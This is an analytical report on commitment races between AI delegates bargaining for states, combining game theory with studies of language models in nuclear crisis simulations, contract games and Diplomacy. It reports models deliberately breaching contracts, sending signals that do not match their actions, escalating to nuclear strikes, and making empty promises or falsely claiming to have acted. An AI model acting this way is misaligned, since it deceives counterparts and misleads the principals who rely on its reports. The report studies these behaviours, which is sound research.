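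One objection is that such clever systems would see this coming. Kokotajlo answers that they would weigh the benefits of thinking longer, but the pressure to be first would still make them commit sooner than is good for them, when they might not yet be very wise. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it. Another objection is that an AI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other bad arguments too, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but didn't want to count on it. He wasn't certain that the problem was a big one, though in 2020 he added a note calling it one of the most important things to think about.

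### The argument applied to states

A version of the argument about AI delegates needs six premises:

1. A side that commits first gains ground.
2. It gains because the other side adapts to commitments it learns about.
3. AI delegates can commit more credibly and more irrevocably than people can.
4. Each side learns of the other's commitment too late to adjust its own.
5. The two sides differ on what is fair, so commitments they make separately tend to clash.
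6. Governments would give delegates the power to make such commitments.

If all six premises hold, AI delegates would commit early, sometimes to incompatible demands, and their states would lose deals that slower human diplomats might have reached.

Premises 2 and 4 are in some tension. If each side always learned of the other's commitment too late, neither side would give way, and committing first would gain nothing. The argument works only if each side expects the other to see its commitment in time and is sometimes wrong about that.

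### What a state gains by going first

A state can gain by committing first. In the model of dividing 100 points, a state that commits to demanding 60 gets 60 if the other state sees this in time, compared with 50 if neither commits. But the first to commit also knows the least. Suppose B could get 30 points without a deal. If A commits to demanding 80 before finding this out, B refuses the remaining 20, and A gets nothing from talks that could have given it up to 70. The incentive to hurry is therefore strongest when each side already has a good idea of what the other will accept, as in a long-running dispute between neighbours.

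Committing early can also benefit both sides. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future. For example, two states that don't know whose waters contain gas might both be glad to agree to share whatever turns up. Once a survey has found the gas, the state that has it has no reason to sign. The two states therefore have to commit before they know, but they do so jointly and each can read what the other is signing, whereas each side in a commitment race binds itself alone.

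### Whether the other side has to give way

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, replied to Kokotajlo that a sensible agent wouldn't reward a commitment made to exploit it. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one of them thinks $5 each is fair. The other commits to taking $6 or nothing. The first agent should then accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other gets just under $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. The same method works for any larger demand, such as $9, which the agent would accept slightly less than five times in nine, so an agent gains nothing by making its demand earlier.

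The drawback of this policy is that the agent sometimes turns down $4 and gets nothing. An agent that considered only the consequences from that moment on would take the $4. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these cases well, but he worried that people might build AI systems that don't, perhaps because under the standard theories of rational choice an agent should make the best of whatever situation it is in.

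A more serious difficulty is that the policy only deters someone who expects it before committing. One reply to this sort of argument, in the discussion of Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), is that the other side may have committed earlier, while expecting you to follow some other policy. You can then refuse to give in, but you still get the conflict. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as exploitation. A state that demands 60 points may sincerely think that it deserves 60 and that its neighbour is the bully for refusing. It could then adopt Yudkowsky's policy itself, using its own idea of the fair share.

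There is little evidence on how readily AI delegates would give way. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), only 27% of 285 conditional threats between language models led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. The models could still back down after making a threat, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to an irreversible commitment. Governments don't always give way, as the Western powers showed in Berlin. A state that expects resistance has less reason to race, but if it misjudges its rival's response, the result is a collision.

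### Whether people believe a machine's threat

Kokotajlo thought AI systems could make devastating commitments much more easily than people, because they could alter their code. The best evidence on whether anyone would believe such commitments comes from surveys about nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In one version of the story, President Putin issues a vague warning to NATO. In another, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

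Among 800 members of the public, those who read about the automated system thought a launch was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed the line than did those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing it (20% compared with 11%). Schwartz and Horowitz then ran a harder test, which left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, on about 1,060 more members of the public and 117 members of Parliament. They found some evidence in all three studies that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective, but they call that evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

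Making the threat explicit also had a large effect. In the first study, 35% of participants given the vague warning thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% of those given an explicit threat of either kind. AI delegates' precise instructions might lead them to make explicit threats. But such threats also made the British public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons, which are drawbacks for the country making the threat.

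The surveys made the commitment easier to believe than it would be in practice. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was switched on. But Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that states cannot yet readily verify the properties of each other's AI systems. A government that runs its own delegate can also usually reprogram it or switch it off, and the other side knows this. To bind itself firmly, a government would need to give up that control in a way that outsiders could check.

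Whether a commitment is irrevocable is therefore separate from whether others believe it. A government can improve its bargaining position at little risk by making a promise that everyone believes but that it could still withdraw. An irrevocable commitment that nobody believes gains nothing and can still cause a collision. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, for example, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but hasn't yet told the Americans about it. AI delegates would be dangerous in the same way if states could lock them more easily than verify them.

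### Locking in before looking

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of incompatible commitments. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

The verification delay also helps explain why delegates would hurry to commit. Suppose the talks last seven days, verification takes one day, and incompatible demands leave both sides with nothing. A delegate that verifies the other's demand before locking in its own gives way and gets 40 points. If both delegates lock in at random moments, the chance that they do so within a day of each other is 1 − (6/7)², or about 27%. Each would average about 37 points.

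A delegate facing such an unhurried opponent could do better by locking in at the start. The opponent would have only a one in seven chance of locking in during the first day, before it could verify the commitment. Otherwise it would see the commitment and give way. The first delegate would average 60 × 6/7, or about 51 points, more than it would get by waiting for the opponent to commit. But if both delegates reason this way, both lock in at the start and get nothing.

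Faster verification makes accidental collisions less common. If verification takes an hour, two delegates that lock in at random moments collide only about 1% of the time. But faster verification also makes going first against an unhurried opponent a bigger advantage, raising the average result to nearly 60 points. Both delegates might still lock in during the first minute. The states would therefore also need some reason not to lock in at once, such as a rule that no commitment takes effect until both sides have had time to read it.

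A delegate could instead commit to demanding 60 unless it finds that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why it might not want to. If the other side knows that the delegate will back down from a clash, it can simply demand more, so the delegate may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional. (The center favours a different kind of conditional commitment, a safe Pareto improvement, which aims to make failure less harmful without changing what each side demands.)

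Delegates may even avoid learning what the other side has committed to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who can each open or close the channels through which they learn of the other's commitments. Suppose Alice plans to use a sophisticated bargaining policy but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. Before she can, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. Alice closes her channel to try to show him that it won't. The danger is that Bob may also close his, and then neither will know what the other has committed to. Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive letters has the same advantage and creates the same risk.

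### Two ideas of a fair share

Late discovery does no harm if the two commitments are compatible. If everyone agreed on what was fair, each side could commit early to its fair share and the demands would be compatible. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* notes that agents may use different rules to decide which agreements are acceptable.

Kokotajlo mentions two such rules, the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions, and an example shows how they can clash. Suppose a gas field between states A and B can produce 100 units a year, and each unit is worth one point to the state that uses it. A can use any amount, but B's only pipeline carries at most 50 units. Neither state can pay the other for gas. Without a treaty, neither state drills and both get zero points. The possible outcomes, with A's points listed first, form an area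 with corners at (0, 0), (0, 50), (50, 50) and (100, 0).

The mathematician John Nash proposed the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here that is an even split, with a product of 50 × 50, or 2,500. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, and making that fraction as large as possible. A could hope for 100 points and B for 50, so A should get twice as much as B. That gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could hope for.

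Both rules are defensible. If B had a bigger pipeline, both would give each side 50 points. The small pipeline rules out only deals that give B more than 50, which neither rule would have selected, so a supporter of Nash sees no reason to change the split. A supporter of Kalai and Smorodinsky would reply that B's best possible outcome has become worse and A's has not. Under the even split, B gets all the gas it can use, while A gets only half of what it can use.

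| A's rule | B's rule | A demands | B demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 50 | 50 | Deal |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 67 | 33 | Deal |
| Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 | 33 | Deal, with 17 units left over |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | 67 | 50 | No deal |

The talks fail only when A insists on 67 units and B insists on 50, because their demands total 117 and the field produces 100. This is one of four combinations, but it is the one in which each state believes in the rule that favours it, and governments often find rules that favour them persuasive.

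Yudkowsky's policy would partly solve this problem. If A proposes 67 for itself, B thinks A deserves only 50 and accepts slightly less than three-quarters of the time. If B proposes an even split, A thinks B deserves only 33 and accepts slightly less than two-thirds of the time. The talks therefore fail about a quarter to a third of the time, even though neither state is trying to exploit the other. That is much better than certain failure and might be tolerable in talks over a gas field, but it would be terrible for ceasefire talks.

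Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make the two sides' demands compatible. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different beliefs or reason differently when they have limited time to compute. Governments also disagree about which principle should apply, a more basic dispute that no calculation can settle. Egypt defends its share of the Nile largely by citing long use and a 1959 treaty with Sudan. Ethiopia, where most of the water originates, was not a party to that treaty and argues for an equitable division.

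Human negotiators often get past such disputes by changing what they are bargaining over. A might help B to build a second pipeline in exchange for more gas now, or the two might find a way to make payments after all. Delegates could do this too, perhaps better than people, as long as they haven't already committed to 67 and 50.

### Whether governments would hand over the power

This argument matters little for states unless governments let their delegates make binding commitments, and no government is publicly known to have done so. The closest precedents are nuclear, such as Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to a lower-level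 official in a protected bunker, so even then a person would decide whether to launch.

American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority to military commanders in some circumstances. In 2019, the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own. Schwartz and Horowitz advise states against building such systems, but worry that the gain in credibility will tempt some to do so.

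Governments seem most willing to delegate decisions when they fear that they will have no time to make them, or that an attack will kill the people who should. Treaty negotiations rarely raise these fears, since a fishing agreement, for example, can usually wait until a minister is available. A government would have more reason to delegate in a fast-moving crisis, for example by letting an AI agree to a ceasefire line while both armies are still moving. Delegation could also happen gradually, if officials start approving their AI's offers without reading them.

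The sixth premise is that one state's decision to delegate would force others to follow. A ministry whose own delegate had to wait for approval might fear that its rival's delegate would always commit first. But having to wait can also be an advantage, as it was for Schelling's agent whose board could not meet. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, so this premise is the least certain of the six. It is also the one that governments can most directly prevent from coming true.

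### Whether smarter agents would avoid the race

Perhaps only fairly stupid AI systems would race to commit. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more intelligent than people, would not need to hurry. It would only have to commit before reading the other side's commitment, and it could think for as long as it liked first.

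The post also describes commitments that do less damage when they clash. Two sides are dividing a pie, and each commits to demanding a share before looking at the other's commitment. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each side destroys some of what the other takes. It first cuts the other's share down to what its own demand would have left over, then destroys another half a percentage point of the pie for each point by which its own final share falls short of its demand.

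If both demand 51%, each cuts the other to 49%, and the further penalties bring both down to 47%. More generally, if both demand *d* percent, where *d* is more than 50, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent, so each point that both add to their demands lowers both shares by three points. Demands of 55% leave each side with 35%, and the 60% demands in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example would leave each with 20%. In the gas example, A would get about 33 units and B about 17. The method works well for small disagreements about what is fair and badly for large ones. It also requires a punishment that the two sides can adjust finely, and it is hard to imagine a state adjusting a war that finely.

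The post's author soon became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by its threats. On 16 April the author described a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose you meet an agent that made itself completely inflexible without knowing how you would respond. You might as well give way, because your giving way can't have encouraged it. But if everyone makes this exception, agents that commit themselves this way win after all, and the race may return. The author still thought the method might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

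Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) gives more general reasons for doubt. Soto argues that a basic trade-off is missing from some people's expectation that superintelligences will avoid commitment races by being updateless, which means following the plan that looked best before they learned certain facts, even after learning them. An agent that responds to what the other side does can always avoid a collision, but the other side can then steer it by committing first. Refusing to respond prevents this, but the agent then has to choose its policy while it knows less. After three seconds of thought, it might commit to being aggressive and miss something it would have noticed a minute later.

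Soto doubts that superintelligences would solve this problem as readily as they would usually solve problems that people find hard, because each would face another superintelligence. As both get better at strategy, each has a more complicated opponent to predict. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that they could easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races. Yudkowsky objected that learning something should never hurt a rational agent, because the agent can respond to the new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. But the earlier self still needs a good plan for dealing with opponents whose beliefs and ideas of fairness it doesn't know.

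Soto's argument seems the stronger one for systems with nothing in common, but it is weaker for delegates that states might use in the next few years. Several governments might rent the same few models, trained on the same books about fairness and negotiation, and two copies of one model may well expect similar things of each other. But the copies would serve different governments, each of which could tell its delegate what to regard as fair.

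### Why loyal delegates can still collide

Much research on AI safety is about alignment, which means that an AI system wants what the people it works for want. An aligned delegate wouldn't sell out its government or pursue its own aims. Alignment would therefore remove some dangers from AI diplomacy, but it wouldn't prevent a commitment race. In the gas example, A's delegate is loyal when it holds out for 67, and so is B's when it holds out for 50.

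Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, show how badly two agents can do even when they want almost the same thing. The agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The overall quality is that of the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is worse than the other's, or 2 if the two are equal. For two states, the service might be monitoring a disease that crosses their border, with a small saving for whichever does less.

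If both choose 7, each gets 9 points. But either could get 10 by dropping to 6, leaving the other with 6. If both choose 6, either could gain by dropping to 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, the worst possible quality, where each gets 2 points. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the bonus can be arbitrarily small relative to the range of qualities, so the agents can be arbitrarily close to perfectly aligned with humanity. The game also describes two agents that are each perfectly aligned with one of two groups of people whose interests conflict only slightly.

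This is closer to the commitment problem. Neither agent binds itself to anything, so it is not a commitment race, and a binding promise by both sides to provide quality 7 would solve it. Alignment alone therefore does not protect states from committing too early or from being unable to commit. Making a delegate more loyal to one government could even make a collision more likely, if the delegate then gave less weight to the other side's interests or to an honest compromise.

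### States with embassies and reputations

Parts of the original argument don't apply to diplomacy. Kokotajlo was especially worried about agents that bargain without communicating. Each predicts what the other would do, perhaps by simulating it, and acts on the prediction. Bluffing is impossible there, because the others respond to what an agent actually thinks, and there is constant pressure to commit before thinking further. Governments can talk to each other, so a minister who wonders whether the neighbouring state has locked in its demands can telephone and ask, or propose that neither side lock in anything until Friday. The answer may be a lie, but the call still makes it less likely that both sides will commit in complete ignorance.

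States also have reputations. Kokotajlo accepts that reputations usually prevent bullying when the stakes are low, since even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money if that will attract more bullies. He argues that they might restrain advanced AI systems less, for several reasons, including that such systems might be harder to retaliate against or might not expect to meet other powerful agents that would punish weakness. These reasons mostly don't apply to a delegate that bargains for a state, because the state still has territory, trade and allies that others can target, and it will have to keep dealing with the same neighbours.

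Repeated dealings can make a large difference. In the disease-monitoring example, suppose each state chooses quality 7 as long as the other always has, and chooses 0 forever after any lapse. Cheating raises one round's payoff from 9 to 10 but cuts the payoff in every later round to 2, so it is not worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in eight.

Conitzer and Oesterheld still warn against relying too much on repetition. They point out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Repeated games also have a great many equilibria, so the players still have to settle on one and may disagree about which is fair. In experiments on networks of players, a gradual change in conditions could make cooperation collapse suddenly from everyone to no one. A reputation can also make a bad commitment harder to drop, because a state that values being known for keeping its word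 may stand by a demand it now regrets.

DiGiovanni's model leaves out reputation and private information. He doubts that private information would change which remedies look most promising, but it matters for judging how likely states are to race to commit. Reputation probably makes such a race less likely than one between isolated AI systems, but private information may make it more likely, because a government that cannot prove its resolve has an extra reason to bind itself early.

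A narrower version of Kokotajlo's argument holds up. The risk is greatest when the stakes are too high for reputation to matter much, the talks move faster than ministers can follow, and delegates can issue binding threats that the other side is slow to verify. A military crisis could meet all these conditions if governments had given their delegates the power to make such threats beforehand. An ordinary trade negotiation would meet few of them, because either government could pause the talks for a week and ask the other what it had promised.

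## How language models threaten, promise and keep their word

Whether AI delegates would race to commit depends partly on how they use threats and promises. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, contract games and the board game Diplomacy. In nearly all of these tests a model could drop a threat or break a promise, so the results are only indirect evidence about irrevocable commitments. But the tests do measure how readily models escalate and how often they do what they said they would, both of which a government would want to know before sending a model to negotiate.

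### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence on threats comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides acted at once, and each saw the other's signal only afterwards.

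Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in 95% of games. He also reports that 95% of games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. The second figure may be slightly too high because it covers every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, including two threats of an all-out attack. An all-out nuclear attack happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two happened when the simulation's random accidents turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

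Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, starting with a symbolic concession, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started, which made up about 7% of actions.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often did less than it had threatened. Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably, but opponents de-escalated only slightly more often after its threats (29% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2). They de-escalated no more often after nuclear-level actions (25%). These rates don't show whether the threats helped, because that depends on how often opponents would have de-escalated anyway.

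Signals were least reliable when the stakes were high. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at the lower levels of escalation, but between a nuclear test explosion and a limited nuclear strike, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time across all levels.

Deadlines seemed to change behaviour sharply. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. The most extreme action it typically took rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening to destroy cities. In one game, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns before it launched a nuclear campaign, and on the turn it launched, Gemini was still citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through.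 Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. In one deadline scenario, losing meant the country's leaders would be imprisoned or executed.

One objection is that a person given the same instructions might well escalate too, because the game rewarded winning. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no agreement could leave both better off, and any concession was close to a losing move. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and another included a warning that the side that struck first would probably survive while the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

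The objection only partly explains the refusal to concede, because under the same rules two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But it explains enough that the refusal should not be read as a fixed trait of these models. The games also can't show how the models would treat an offer like the swap of river for bay, since players couldn't make one.

### The same question asked five times

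Models escalate much less when there is nothing to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. About half the scenarios concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options reordered each time.

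In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference between their results. Much of the nuclear use in Payne's game probably came from its rules or from the pressure that built up over many turns.

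In the arms-control scenarios, the models advised on whether a state should cooperate with an agreement limiting nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM-4.7 recommended against cooperating 72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69%, while ERNIE 4.5 favoured cooperation in 59% of answers and GPT-5.2 in 56%. A model's restraint in a crisis was a poor predictor of these answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models did.

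The refusals probably overstate the models' opposition to arms control, because the only options were to cooperate or not. When the researchers reran a small sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a human negotiator usually would.

The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. Runs agreed more often on arms control (65%), partly because those prompts offered only two options. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness, and a stricter one would make each model's answers more consistent but no better. Gemini, the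 most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, also recommended nuclear use most often.

A government would learn little about what its delegate will do from one rehearsal before a summit. A rival that could rent the same model might run it hundreds of times and learn how often the model gives way under pressure, but still not know what it would do at the summit.

The models also advised countries differently, recommending a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some states plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. But it means the same model could be a noticeably tougher delegate for one government than for another.

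### Striking first, and talk that binds nobody

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closer to the logic of going first. In each period of the game, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace is second best, a war in which both attack is third, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst. Chupilkin ran each version of the game 80 times, 20 times with each of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

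| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |

When both agents know which period is last, they expect an attack in it, because nobody can punish one afterward. They then have no reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the start.

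In the basic version of Chupilkin's game, nearly all the wars began in the first period. The agents took an irreversible step before learning anything about each other, as in a commitment race. But the incentives differ, because an agent in this game that expects an attack does best to attack as well, while a state in the game of dividing 100 points does best to give way if it expects its rival to commit. So the high rate of war shows that models will strike first when fear of an attack makes that the better choice, but not that they would lock in a demand when a collision is their worst outcome.

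Although the messages were not binding, allowing them reduced wars by about a third. An agent could read the other's message only before the next period's choice, and nearly all the wars in this version also began in the first period. Most of the reduction must therefore have come before either agent had read a message. Perhaps knowing they would be able to talk made the agents more willing to wait.

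Talk also reduces accidental collisions. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two models exchange up to five messages each and then order supplies from a shared pool at the same time. If their orders add up to more than the pool holds, they collide and both get nothing. When their goals conflicted most sharply, pairs of identical models collided in about 30% of rounds, compared with 78% when they could not talk. Pairs of different models collided in only about 19% of rounds, which counts somewhat against the hope that states renting the same model would find their demands compatible. Unlike two states with irrevocable positions, the models could order again in the next round, and they earned something in 83% of the rounds after a collision.

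*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) tested how non-binding messages affect the consistency of models' play. Four small open models played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. The models changed their action between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. This result doesn't show that models keep their promises, because a model that promised to cooperate and then cheated in every round would count as perfectly steady.

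Most of the drop also came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched actions almost every round when they had no messages. The other two changed much less, by 8 and 15 percentage points. In a more encouraging result from the study, both players chose the first of their two actions together more often with messages, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players cooperated.

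### Breaking contracts when it pays

A promise is harder to keep once the other side has done its part. In the river example, B would not remove its pumps because A might then keep fishing. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tests almost this situation with three fairly recent models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol. The models negotiated catering contracts and also carried out contracts that the researchers had written. Those contracts ran for 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. The models could not renegotiate them, and no court would enforce the terms. In one set of games, each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did.

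The models broke the contract with this cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, usually withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. This earned it only about 6% more than a program that always complied. As suppliers, Claude broke 42% of contracts, GPT-5.6-Sol 29% and Gemini 16%.

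Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the breaches, because their rate barely changed when the contracts became easier to fulfil. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done partly by AI, 94% of the customers' breaches looked deliberate, as did 56% of the suppliers'. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped.

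The instructions had told the models only to maximise their own gain. When the researchers told them not to break a contract first, or gave them incentives to comply, such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 3% and 13%. So the breaches depend largely on what the principal asks for, and a government could ask for better conduct. But the other government can't see the instructions, and a state that wanted to cheat would also say that it had told its delegate to be honest.

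Ministries and armies usually carry out a signed treaty, so these results matter less for the final text than for promises a delegate makes and keeps during the talks. They would matter more if states also let AI systems run what the treaty governs, such as the release of water from a shared dam.

### Which contracts helped

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) examine whether models do better when they can bind each other to agreements. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares. Each must pay a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on some boards neither can finish alone. A player can promise to pay for the other's later moves, but nothing forces it to keep that promise.

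Six models, each playing a copy of itself, failed to honour 32% of these promises on average. The differences between models were enormous:

| Model | Promises not honoured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% |
| Llama Scout | 53% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% |

Some of these failures were not betrayals, because a player may have run out of chips. All six models are older or smaller than the best ones now available.

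Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another model turned the agreed terms into code, which both players had to approve, and software made the payments. A player that couldn't pay scored zero. In another version, the terms stayed in ordinary language, and a model acting as judge reread the whole negotiation on each turn to decide whether the contract covered the next move.

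On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with one in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to finish. But players with an ordinary-language contract made about half as many further deals. When they turned one down, they nearly always gave the existing contract as the reason, even though it wasn't sufficient. They seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it settled the matter.

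Contracts had less effect on boards where one player could finish alone. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. Another kind of contract let players share points at the end, and 39% of these agreements on such boards gave points to only one player.

For diplomacy, the most encouraging detail is that both players read and approved the coded terms before anything became binding. This removes the main danger of a commitment race, in which each side binds itself alone. But the software controlled every chip, and no comparable system can move a country's troops or open its markets when a treaty requires it. Treaties also use ordinary language partly because governments want some room for interpretation.

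### Promises a delegate has no means to keep

A delegate can also break its word because it never had the means to keep it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" when they won't run again until the user writes. The researchers sent models 293 requests for later action, and varied whether the model had a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass the task to a person.

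When four small open models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have already acted in 46% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also judged the replies. Better models have mostly learned to decline or ask a question. But even when they had the right tool, all five models sometimes promised to act and did not use it.

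Telling the small models when they would run nearly halved their failures where they could not do the task, but made no difference where they had a working scheduler. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones removed more failures, but the models then refused some requests they could have met.

These were promises to users, and nobody gained by making them. But some models promised that a colleague would call back, though they had no way to ask anyone. An AI delegate could just as easily promise that its parliament will approve a treaty or that its navy will withdraw on Friday. The other government might take such a promise for a deliberate lie.

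### The board game Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has been a test of AI negotiation for years because its players both make promises and break them. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, and no rule requires them to keep their promises.

The landmark system was Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. It combined a language model with a separate planning program and scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games of Diplomacy. Its designers tried to make its messages match the moves it was planning, but it could still change its plans and abandon an ally. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later analysis that attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy and much less to its messages.

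Ordinary Diplomacy has the same weakness as Payne's crises, because a player wins by taking territory from others. In 2023 another group of researchers created a variant, Welfare Diplomacy, to avoid this. Players earn points by supporting fewer armies than they could, and nobody wins outright, so all seven can do well. Language models of the time earned high scores as a group, but a player willing to attack could easily exploit them.

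Cicero needed special training on human games. Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without such training, and tested each model as France in 20 games against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored best, and o3 kept much better relations with the other players. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was small enough to be chance when messages were allowed, but clear when they were removed. The researchers suggest that o3 had been reluctant to attack its allies, which would mean that non-binding promises restrained it somewhat. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

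The instructions again made a large difference. For Mistral-Small, another small model, the share of orders telling a unit to stay put fell from 59% to 24% under prompts written to praise attack and describe defensive orders as wasted turns. The wording of a government's instructions could therefore make its delegate more aggressive than the government intended.

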